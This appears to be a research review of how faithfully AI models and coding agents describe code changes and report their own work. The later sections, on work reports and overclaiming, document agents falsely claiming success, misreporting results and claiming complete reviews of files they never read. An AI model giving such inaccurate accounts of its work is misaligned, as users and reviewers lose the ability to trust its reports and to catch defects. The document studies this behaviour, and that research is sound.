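A reviewer also has a harder task than the person who judged the test, because they see only one summary. After an edit to a sorting function, GPT-4 correctly wrote that the function first checks whether the list is longer than 2. This counted as a pass because the number in the earlier summary was 1. To spot the bug from the new summary alone, a reviewer would have to realise that a list of two items still needs sorting.

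GPT-5.2 used words such as "bug" or "incorrect" in more than 48% of the cases where it passed, or at least 62 of 128. A reader with only one summary would therefore have received an explicit warning about roughly 41% of the edits.

### Names as clues to intent

The function in the heap example is still named `get_min` after the edit, and models rely heavily on names. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in working code with uninformative ones without changing its behaviour. GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and three other models lost between 11 and 20 points. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game when the code had its original names, but described the renamed version line by line and never identified the game. Scores changed much less on solutions to programming-contest problems, where names are short and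 the algorithm shows the purpose.

Misleading names can sway a model's answers as well as remove a clue. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programs given names taken from unrelated code, and their answers often moved towards what those names suggested. Different prompts and further training didn't eliminate the problem. The models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

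This can matter in code review even when programmers choose names in good faith. They name a function after what it should do, so a serious bug makes the name misleading.

### False statements in commit messages

The mutation test uses artificial bugs, whereas *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) examines what models wrote about real code changes. Three small models that the researchers had fine-tuned for these tasks each wrote commit messages for 268 changes and review comments for 264 others, for a total of 1,596 texts.

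Two of the researchers labelled the texts by working through a flowchart. They counted a text as sound if it meant the same as the one a person had originally written. If it didn't, they labelled it a hallucination if it clearly departed from the code, the task or its own logic. They labelled the rest informative or uninformative, or "unsure" if judging the text would take more knowledge of the project.

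Depending on the model, 14.2% to 21.6% of commit messages and 42.8% to 47.0% of review comments were hallucinations. Most of the hallucinated commit messages contradicted the code. One described a fix for "protocol version 3" of a program called Nomad, but the new code applied only to versions below 3.

The real rates may be higher, because the labellers were unsure about many texts, including 16.4% of one model's commit messages and 43.2% of another's review comments. The labels are also uncertain, because in the second of two practice rounds the labellers' agreement on commit messages was only 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.96 after they discussed their disagreements, but by then they were no longer judging independently.

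Liu and colleagues also tested 26 automatic measures for detecting hallucinations, such as a model's confidence in each word it wrote. Given one hallucinated and one sound commit message, the best single measure would pick out the hallucinated one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For review comments, the figure was 57%. Combining measures raised these figures to 75% and 69%. The combined measures classified about 78% of commit messages correctly, but passing every message would have done as well because about four in five were sound. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a newer detector for review comments with an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 would mean no misses or false alarms.

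General-purpose models make far fewer false statements than these small ones. In *CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote messages for 1,000 changes. According to a model used as a judge, 98.5% to 100% of each model's messages mentioned only changes that were in the diff. The judge wasn't accurate enough to support such precise figures, since it disagreed with human labels on this question about 10% of the time. It also marked half of a sample of human-written messages as failing, which seems far too many.

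Human raters were nearly as positive about newer models. Ren, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information*, had two people rate messages for 50 changes. Messages that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from the diff alone averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.01 for the human-written originals. The models' messages averaged only 3.5 for completeness, and the originals 3.18. A 3 means that the message gives the main change but omits important information. Omissions therefore seem to be a bigger problem than false statements in these models' messages.

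A model can score high for correctness while describing only the intent of a change, because most changes that an established project accepts do roughly what their authors meant. The mutation test makes intent and behaviour differ every time, so it finds failures that a test on ordinary commits would miss. Coding agents' real pull requests, some of which also have mismatched descriptions, probably fall between these two cases.

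### When a description of intent exposes a bug

A description of the intent can also help a reviewer. Someone who reads "returns the smallest element" beside `return self.heap[-1]` has a reason to ask whether the last item is the smallest.

Twist and Zhang (2026), in *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested whether models could benefit in a similar way. A model summarised a faulty function, then rewrote it from the summary alone. If the summary described the intent accurately and in enough detail, the new version should not contain the bug. Eight models tried this on 164 short Python functions, each with a bug inserted by hand.

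| What the model did | Bugs fixed (average of eight models) |
|---|---|
| Repaired the code directly | 52.4% |
| Wrote a plain summary first | 37.9% |
| Wrote a summary that inferred the expected behaviour | 38.3% |
| Wrote a summary after being told that a bug was making a test fail | 57.4% |

Plain summaries made repair less successful, so they must often have passed on the bug or left out details that the new function needed. Asking for the expected behaviour hardly helped. Summaries beat direct repair only when the model was told that the code was failing a test, and then by just 5 points. The direct-repair prompt didn't mention a failing test, which may account for some of that gain.

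The gain almost vanished when each model worked on functions it had itself written incorrectly. Summaries made with the warning about a bug led to a fix in 5.2% of these cases, compared with 4.6% for direct repair. Twist and Zhang suggest that the summary often came from the same misunderstanding as the faulty code.

Model-written comments seem to help people fix bugs even when the code has changed since the comments were written. In *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation*, Mitra, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 22 computer science students to fix bugs in C and C++ files. The researchers inserted the bugs after models had written the comments, so the comments described working code and could conflict with the faulty version. Students took an average of 34.4 minutes without comments, 26.4 with the projects' original comments and 17.1 with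 the best generated comments, which OpenAI's o3 wrote using the projects' design documents.

It isn't clear how much of the saving came from conflicts between comments and code. No student saw comments that a model had written after the bug was introduced, which would have been the natural comparison. The best comments also saved about 18 minutes on a different task, replacing a function the researchers had deleted, so much of the benefit may have come from making unfamiliar code easier to follow. The study timed how long students took to fix a bug they knew was there, so it can't show whether they would have noticed it in an ordinary review.

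A description of intent can expose a bug only if someone compares it with the code and the description doesn't share the mistake. The students' comments didn't share it because they came from the code as it was before the bug. But if a coding agent misunderstood the task, its code and its description will probably both be wrong in the same way. The reviewer then needs a statement of intent that the agent didn't write, such as the user's original request.

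If the agent understood the task but made a mistake in the code, its description can still state the intended behaviour correctly. A reviewer of the payment change who compares "on timeout" in the description with `except Exception` in the code will find the bug, but one who reads only the description will think the change does what the team wanted.

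## Pull request descriptions by coding agents on GitHub

Coding agents have opened millions of pull requests on GitHub. The public record includes whether a project merged each one and how long that took, but not what reviewers understood or missed. Researchers can therefore study whether descriptions match diffs and whether pull requests with certain descriptions are merged faster or more often, but not whether a description helped anyone find a defect.

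### Copilot for Pull Requests

In March 2023, GitHub began a limited trial of Copilot for Pull Requests, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe changes that people submitted. A developer typed a marker such as `copilot:summary` into the description, and the tool replaced it with a summary. Other markers produced a poem or a list of changes with links to the code.

*Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) compared 18,256 pull requests that used an AI tool for writing descriptions with 54,188 that didn't, all from the same group of projects. Projects merged 84% of the pull requests that used the tool and 71% of the others. The researchers weighted the data so that the two groups were alike on 17 characteristics, such as the size of the change and the author's experience. After weighting, using the tool was associated with 19.3 hours less review time and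 1.57 times the odds of being merged.

The paper overstates this as a 1.57 times higher chance of merging, when 1.57 is the ratio of the odds. Projects merged 76% of the pull requests that didn't use the tool and had reached a decision. Multiplying those odds by 1.57 gives a merge rate of about 83%, which is only about 1.1 times as high.

Weighting also can't correct for everything. Developers chose when to use the tool, and they may have asked for a summary more often when a change was finished and tidy. The tool could also have affected some of the 17 characteristics, including description length (a median of 1,825 characters with the tool and 343 without) and the number of comments. Adjusting for those could partly hide or exaggerate its effect. The comparison still has an advantage over later studies of agents, because people submitted the changes in both groups and the main known difference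 was the text.

The researchers found 311 pull requests in which developers edited the generated text, although their filters excluded others. Some edits corrected facts, such as changing "unused methods" to "duplicate method definitions". One developer crossed out a whole summary and wrote, "Nope, you didn't get it this time". Developers also added information that the tool often couldn't get from the diff, such as the purpose of the change. Nobody checked the unedited summaries, so the small number of edits could mean that most summaries were accurate or that few developers read them closely.

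### Which descriptions go with merging

*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analyses what descriptions contain in 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects. Every pull request had a reviewer other than its author. The data end in 2019, before coding agents existed.

Descriptions that explained the code were associated with 12% to 20% higher odds of merging. Those that asked for a particular kind of feedback were associated with 64% to 72% higher odds, but also with more comments and a longer wait, so the request seems to have led reviewers to engage more. Stating the purpose of the change made no detectable difference to merging. Together, the six elements analysed explained less than 1% of the variation in merge decisions. The researchers left out the reason for the change, which is what reviewers want most, because the model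 that labelled the descriptions couldn't identify it reliably.

Most research on agents' descriptions uses AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, and often the same subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars. Studies that share these data can't independently confirm each other. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents that wrote them are now well over a year old.

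Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, used this set to compare five agents.

| Agent | Style of description | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 0.90 hours |
| Claude Code | Long, with emoji | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | Few headings or lists | 53.8% | 8.91 hours |
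| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that headings and lists may help reviewers understand a change sooner, but they acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could also explain the pattern. Each agent has its own style, so there are effectively only five cases to compare, and Codex made smaller changes than most of the other agents.

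The median completed Codex pull request took 0.02 hours, or about 72 seconds, which is too short for the description's layout to have mattered much. Many users had probably looked at the work before the pull request existed, or never looked at it closely.

Two other studies seem to disagree about how much the text matters. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) used information available when a pull request opened to predict whether it would be merged. Their best models had an F1 score above 0.95, and "textual clarity" was among the most influential predictors. However, they measured the text by features such as its length and whether it contained links or code blocks, which have little to do with whether it is true. The score is also less impressive than it looks, because predicting a merge every time gives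 an F1 score of 0.87 if projects merge 77% of pull requests.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the description hardly mattered once the model included information about the submitter. For agents' pull requests, the submitter's attributes accounted for 76% of the model's explanatory power and the description for about 0.4%. The most important attribute was whether the same account opened and merged the pull request. The same account did both for 77.5% of merged pull requests by agents and 57.6% of those by people.

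The two results are compatible if the text partly reveals which agent wrote it. Codex and Copilot write differently and have very different merge rates, so when a model isn't given the agent's identity, the length of a description can help it predict whether the pull request will be merged. Descriptions would then be useful for prediction even if they never changed a reviewer's mind.

### Merging without much review

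A pull request may have had no independent check if the same account opened and merged it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61.4% of the 33,596 pull requests had no review, and that most of the rest had been reviewed only by AI tools. Their counts imply that a person reviewed about 16%.

This low figure depends heavily on which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, by the same counts. The comments differed more, with about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests in those projects giving instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

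Other projects review far more of their pull requests. In a set of AI research and development projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also found lower review coverage for agents' pull requests, though coverage was improving.

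Even when a human reviews a pull request, its merge or rejection is hard to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 717 pull requests by hand in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* Of the 364 that were merged, 79.1% showed no revision in response to feedback and no corrections by a reviewer. A reviewer may have checked such a change carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have read only the title. Of the 353 rejected, only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, which fits the earlier studies of rejected fixes.

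Studies of the code itself give further reason not to treat a merge as a sign that someone looked for defects:

- *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' pull requests that nobody had commented on. The accepted and rejected ones had similar effects on code complexity, quality problems and security vulnerabilities.
- Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran an automatic code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that merging doesn't reliably reflect quality.
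- *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that most of the tests merged with agents' performance fixes also passed on the unfixed code. Those tests could not have shown a reviewer that the fix worked.

Light review hasn't obviously led to more reverts, though. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that projects reverted Codex's at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. Revert rates for the other three agents were not statistically distinguishable from the human rate. Projects can only revert faults that someone has noticed, so these results are reassuring mainly about faults that are easy to notice.

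### A score for mismatched descriptions

Gong and colleagues measured whether agents' descriptions match their diffs. They scored 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev with this formula:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type.

Each part runs from 0 to 1. "Scope" compares the description's length with the amount of code changed. "File type" checks whether the diff contains the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. "Task type" checks whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". A score below 0.61 counts as a mismatch.

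Suppose a pull request labelled as a bug fix has the description "Fix the login redirect and add tests", but the diff contains no tests. With invented scores of 0.9 for scope, 0 for file type and 1 for task type, the weighted total is 0.27 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.57, which counts as a mismatch.

The weights make some errors much easier to detect than others. If the other two parts are perfect, a description with a zero for file type scores 0.60, just below the threshold, but one with a zero for scope scores 0.70 and passes. So even a description far too short for its diff will pass unless something else is also wrong.

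The score also does not account for what the code does. The payment description from earlier leaves out that the code retries on every error, but it would probably still score close to 1 because it is short, like its diff, mentions no missing files, and sounds like a bug fix.

To choose the threshold and test the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests as matching, partly matching or mismatched, and counted partial matches as matches. Of the pull requests the score flagged, 74.2% were mismatched (a precision of 0.742), and it found 54.8% of all the mismatched ones (a recall of 0.548). These rates imply that the sample contained 42 mismatches and that the score caught 23 of them, missed 19 and raised 8 false alarms.

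### How common mismatches are

The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. A simple correction is to multiply 406 by the precision, which leaves about 301 real mismatches. Dividing 301 by the recall to include those the score missed gives about 550 mismatches, or 2.4%.

Even this estimate is probably too low. Flagged pull requests made up about 5% of the labelled sample but only 1.7% of the full set, so the sample overstates the score's recall. Of the sample's 569 unflagged pull requests, 19 (3.3%) were mismatched. If the same share of the full set's 22,841 unflagged pull requests were mismatched, that would add about 760 to the 301, bringing the total to roughly 4.6% of the full set.

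That second estimate may be too high. The researchers spread their sample across agents and score ranges, so the unflagged part probably contains too many borderline cases. A reasonable guess is that 2% to 5% of these descriptions clearly failed to match the diff, and others matched it only partly.

The rate varied about twentyfold between agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged as mismatched | Flagged ones accepted | Others accepted |
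|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Gong and colleagues sorted 432 pull requests whose descriptions partly or wholly mismatched the code changes by type of mismatch. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes the agent never made. In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it contained placeholder or generic text. Claims of changes that were never made accounted for 74.0% of Copilot's cases, while omissions accounted for 52.8% of Cursor's.

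These shares probably understate omissions, because the researchers found most of the 432 cases by labelling pull requests that the score had flagged, and the score is bad at detecting omissions. This undercount matters because readers were also bad at detecting omissions in the experiments with assertions and with business users.

Many of the mismatches the score did find look easy to spot with the paper's three checks for an empty diff, an overly brief description, or leftover template text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), "[Failed]" or "I'm starting to work on it". The checks take only seconds, so they are worth doing even though the payment description would pass them.

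### Whether mismatches cost trust

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues suggest on this basis that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in agents. But 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests came from Copilot, and projects accepted only 8 of those.

The paper doesn't give the acceptance rates without Copilot, but they can be calculated from its table. Without Copilot, there are 172 flagged pull requests, and projects accepted 107 of them, or about 62%. They accepted about 82% of the 20,400 others. Leaving out this one agent therefore shrinks the gap from 52 percentage points to 20.

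Unfinished work could explain much of the gap for Copilot. If an agent opens a pull request, writes down its plan and then fails or gets cancelled, the description will list changes that the diff doesn't contain. Maintainers will close the pull request because there is nothing to merge, whatever they think of the agent. The review activity fits this explanation, since flagged pull requests received fewer reviews than the others (an average of 0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64). A reviewer who had caught a false claim might be expected to mention it. Gong and colleagues don't report acceptance separately for empty or unfinished pull requests, which would be the best test.

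Some of the remaining gap may have the same cause. If projects had accepted the 172 flagged pull requests at each agent's usual rate, they would have accepted about 142 instead of 107. Codex's pull requests account for about 32 of the 35 fewer acceptances. Placeholder or incomplete text made up 39.8% of Codex's mismatches.

Gong and colleagues ran a statistical model that controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, and mismatches were still associated with lower acceptance. Controlling for the agent accounts for Copilot's lower overall acceptance rate, but not for the possibility that Copilot's mismatches mostly come from abandoned work while another agent's mostly come from careless descriptions of finished work.

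Flagged pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for the others. The paper describes the difference as around 40 wasted hours per pull request, but most of that is waiting time, when nobody need be working on the change. A few extreme cases also raise the average substantially. The paper's breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 flagged pull requests that were merged, and those 112 took about 34 hours on average. The other three must therefore have averaged about five weeks.

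Outside Copilot, projects merged most of the flagged pull requests. Some were false alarms, and some probably contained good code with a bad description, which a busy maintainer might reasonably accept. In others, the reviewer may have believed the description. The data can't separate these cases, because projects often merge without review and nobody asked the reviewers what they thought. An experiment could test the claim about trust by showing reviewers the same diff with either an accurate or an inaccurate description, then observing how they review the agent's next change.

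### Agents' descriptions compared with people's

Two studies from January 2026 report more favourable results for agents' descriptions. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, and concluded that agents' descriptions are "generally coherent" with the code. On every measure of similarity, agents' descriptions matched the diff slightly better than people's did.

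One kind of similarity measure counts shared words, giving more weight to rare ones. The other uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. With CodeBERT, one such model, the median similarity was 0.938 for agents and 0.935 for people, out of a maximum of 1.

A description can be very similar to a diff and still be false. "Retries on timeout" and "retries on every error" use nearly the same words and concern the same subject, so both should score about the same against the payment diff. The researchers also removed the plus and minus signs from the diffs before comparing them, so a measure based on shared words would give "adds a password check" the same score whether the diff adds the check or deletes it.

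It is also unclear how high a score must be to indicate a match. Even the lowest CodeBERT score for an agent's description was 0.72, and the paper doesn't report what a description would score against an unrelated diff. Gong and colleagues tried a different embedding model for finding mismatches. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct.

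Ogenrwot and Businge's data also includes only merged pull requests. More than 70% of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged were never merged, so most of the clearest mismatches would be missing from that data. Both findings can be true, since a few per cent of bad descriptions would barely move a median.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents' commit messages matched the code changes more closely than people's did, with a median similarity of 0.72 compared with 0.68. People did slightly better on whole pull requests, with 0.88 compared with 0.86. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe individual commits precisely but struggle to combine them into an overall summary.

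The second comparison, however, measures only how closely the pull request description resembles the commit messages. It doesn't involve the code, so an agent that makes the same false claim in both places will score well. At least half of the agents' pull requests had only one commit, so there were no separate commit messages to combine.

The commit comparison uses the code indirectly, because Pham and Ghaleb compared each real message with one that a small model wrote from the diff. The result depends on the small model describing the change correctly, and Liu and colleagues found in their study of commit messages that models of this kind often don't. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture whether a description is factually correct.

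### Performance claims tested by running the code

A description can match its diff and still be wrong about the change's effect. For example, an agent may write "cache the results to make loading faster" after adding a cache that makes loading slower. Running the program can reveal this, but comparing the description with the diff is unlikely to.

*Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,343 pull requests in which coding agents tried to make Python programs faster or use fewer resources. Of these, 57.3% supported the claimed improvement with reasoning alone or offered no evidence. Only 16.5% cited a benchmark (a measured comparison of performance).

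The researchers had another agent write a test program for each change without seeing the description, then measured the code before and after the change. They also recorded operating system and processor activity to check the reason that a description usually gives for the improvement. For example, a program that now "reads the file once" should make fewer requests to read files.

Of the 82 pull requests in the analysis, 32 made the test program at least 5% faster, 28 made no clear difference and 22 made it slower. The expected sign of the claimed reason appeared in 34 pull requests, including 28 of the 32 faster cases but only 3 of the 22 slower ones.

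In one of the exceptions, Copilot claimed to speed up a photo application by loading items only when needed. The new version was 12% faster, so a simple timing test would have supported the description. But the new version also read about two and a half times as much data as before and ran 32 threads instead of 19, so the measurements didn't support Copilot's explanation for the speed-up. A maintainer who believed the explanation might be surprised by how the application behaves on a machine with a slow disk.

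These results are preliminary, and a "slower" result doesn't always mean that the agent was wrong. A cache helps only if a program requests the same thing repeatedly, and a test written without seeing the description might not do that. In another change to the photo application, the agent switched to ready-made thumbnails and the program became 11 times slower, but the test folder contained 500 unrelated files. A maintainer of the project would know better than either agent whether real users have folders like that.

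## Coding agents' reports of their own finished work

In a work report, a coding agent may say that the tests passed, that an error is gone or that a fix is live on the server. A diff can't confirm these claims, just as it can't confirm performance gains. To check them, the reader has to try the result or read the session record, which contains the commands the agent ran and their output.

### Claims that agents took back

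*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* draws its false claims from SWE-chat, a public set of developers' conversations with coding agents. The researchers looked for cases in which a user challenged something in an agent's report and the agent then conceded or corrected it. Of 1,221 episodes that an earlier study had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, 297 qualified. Because agents sometimes give in to a user who is mistaken, the researchers also checked each disputed claim against the session's records. They could establish what had gone wrong in 339 of 395 claims.

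| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent started a plugin on its own, with a stand-in for the real program, and reported that it should start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported that the number of to-do files had risen from 6 to 14. It had created four, so there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent explained that a tool doesn't print its closing message in trial runs. The user produced a trial run with the message in it. |
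| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR". The project had merged the pull request over an hour before the agent wrote the fix. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. In 110 of the claims that overstated success, the agent said something was complete when part of it was missing. In another 71, it promised behaviour that the code didn't provide under some condition, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result, such as the plugin test, as proof that the whole thing worked.

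Somebody caught all of these claims. A user who is told an error is fixed will complain if it reappears after a server restart, but a user who is told there are 14 to-do files may never count them. Overstated success therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of the ones people caught.

### Two reports that contained real work

In the database case, the user had reported errors about missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread the routine only after this, and found that it discarded every SQL statement. The routine handled the SQL in chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment, and every chunk did.

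The mistake is easy to make. In the sketch below, which is not the agent's code, the program splits a file of SQL at the semicolons and tries to skip the comments, which begin with two hyphens:

```python
for chunk in schema.split(";"):
    if chunk.strip().startswith("--"):
        continue
    database.execute(chunk)
```

If the file has the comment `-- One row per user` above each `CREATE TABLE` statement, the comment and the statement are in the same chunk, and the program skips both. A reviewer who compared the report with the diff would have found the new calls. The word "ensures" was the false part, and to check it the reviewer would have had to read the routine closely or look in the database.

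The other case concerned an existing pull request from a contributor's fork (a separate copy of the project). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main project, while the pull request followed a branch in the fork, so the pull request hadn't changed. The user noticed because it still showed conflicts. The agent tried pushing to a different branch name, which had no effect. It eventually found that it was using the wrong repository, pushed the merged work to the fork and confirmed that the pull request could be merged.

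The 225 passing tests were good evidence that the code worked, but they didn't show where it was. Someone who spot-checked this report by rerunning the tests would have become more confident that the job was done.

### The cost of following up

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times leave out the gaps between the agent's output and the user's next message, so they don't include most of the time users spent reading, thinking or testing.

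Much of this work would have been necessary anyway. Someone had to create the tables, and an honest report ("I added the calls but haven't checked that the tables exist") would have led to the same repair. The false claim delays the user's discovery of the problem, and they may do more work that relies on the claim in the meantime. The study measured neither the delay nor the extra work.

Users were dissatisfied in 40% of their messages about these problems, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. The software was often still broken, which probably annoyed them as much as the false report did.

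### Unfaithful claims in a random sample

Admitted errors can't show how common unfaithful reports are, so the researchers drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat and took one report from each where they could, for a total of 435. They compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what they established. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

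By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. The margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, but it accounts only for random sampling error. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their sessions and worked on public projects, so the rate inside companies could differ.

The unfaithful claims were concentrated in a minority of reports. About 480 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful, judging by the accuracy figures for a detector that the researchers tried on most of this sample. Sixty-two reports had one unfaithful claim and 43 had two, which accounts for at most 148. The 57 reports with three or more, 13% of the sample, must therefore have contained at least two thirds of the total. Of the 162 affected reports, 100 had more than one unfaithful claim, so a reader who finds one has reason to look for others.

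The 37% figure includes both trivial and serious errors. In one report, for example, the agent said a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button to see the next page. Few people would call that error dangerous.

### Why 37% and 1.7% do not conflict

Gong and colleagues' score flagged only 1.7% of agents' pull request descriptions as mismatched. The corrected estimate of 2% to 5% is still far below the other study's 37%, but the two studies measured different things.

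Pull request descriptions mostly list changes, and an agent rarely gets those badly wrong because it has just made them. Work reports also make claims about tests, behaviour and delivery, and most of the problems in the admitted cases were in those claims.

The studies also counted errors differently. A report with one inaccurate claim out of ten counts towards the 37%. Gong and colleagues treated a description that partly matched its diff as a match, so a description with one inaccurate claim out of ten could easily have passed.

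The largest difference is probably the standard of proof. The mismatch score doesn't measure what the code does. If the agent in the database case had opened a pull request called "Fix missing tables by initialising the schema at startup", the score would probably have been high, because the diff contained the calls. The work-report researchers checked what the routine did with the SQL. No study has checked a large sample of pull request descriptions that closely. If one did, the rate would almost certainly be well above 1.7%.

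These samples do not establish that agents are more honest in pull requests than in reports. The pull requests are older and came mostly from Codex, while the SWE-chat sessions date from early 2026 and used mostly Claude models. A fair comparison would use a pull request and a report from the same session.

### Self-reporting among developers' complaints

The 1,221 episodes behind the admitted cases came from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to find "misalignment" episodes, which they define as breakdowns that become visible when a developer corrects the agent or objects. Human checks of 200 episodes suggest that about 93% were genuine.

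The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, usually by claiming success too early. Only violating an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could fall into more than one category.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or roughly one for every six sessions, though some sessions had several. It also leaves out every false claim that the developer believed, since methods that depend on complaints can't detect these cases of overreliance.

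Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting makes up a growing share of episodes, but the number of episodes per user message is falling, so false reports may not be becoming more frequent. The increase in share is not statistically significant when code editors and command-line agents are analysed separately. Inaccurate self-reporting accounts for 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.36% in editors. Because command-line sessions were concentrated later in the study, part of the increase may come from the change in tools.

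### Long reviews with a record of what the agent read

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents long reviewing jobs and recorded which files each agent looked at. This let them tell whether an agent's account of its review was true without relying on complaints.

Agents had five jobs: audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files), vet 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next few weeks of work from 519 documents. For the commercial models, the researchers confirmed that each job's files would fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. In the prompts, they asked agents to state how they had scoped the review and put no pressure on them to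 mislead.

The test leniently counted a file as read if a single line unique to that file reached the agent, even through a search or a subagent (a second agent that the first assigns part of a job). If the agent had missed any file, another model judged whether its final report falsely claimed a complete review, didn't mention the gap, or admitted it. The researchers call the first two outcomes misleading.

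Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three jobs involving code. The last two columns cover only reviews in which the agent missed at least one file.

| Model | Looked at every file | Falsely claimed a complete review | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
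| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56.4% | 96.2% |
| All | 32.1% | 52.8% | 80.4% |

Some of the false claims were blatant. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full after looking at one. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had missed 46. One of the missed modules contained a planted defect that its review didn't mention.

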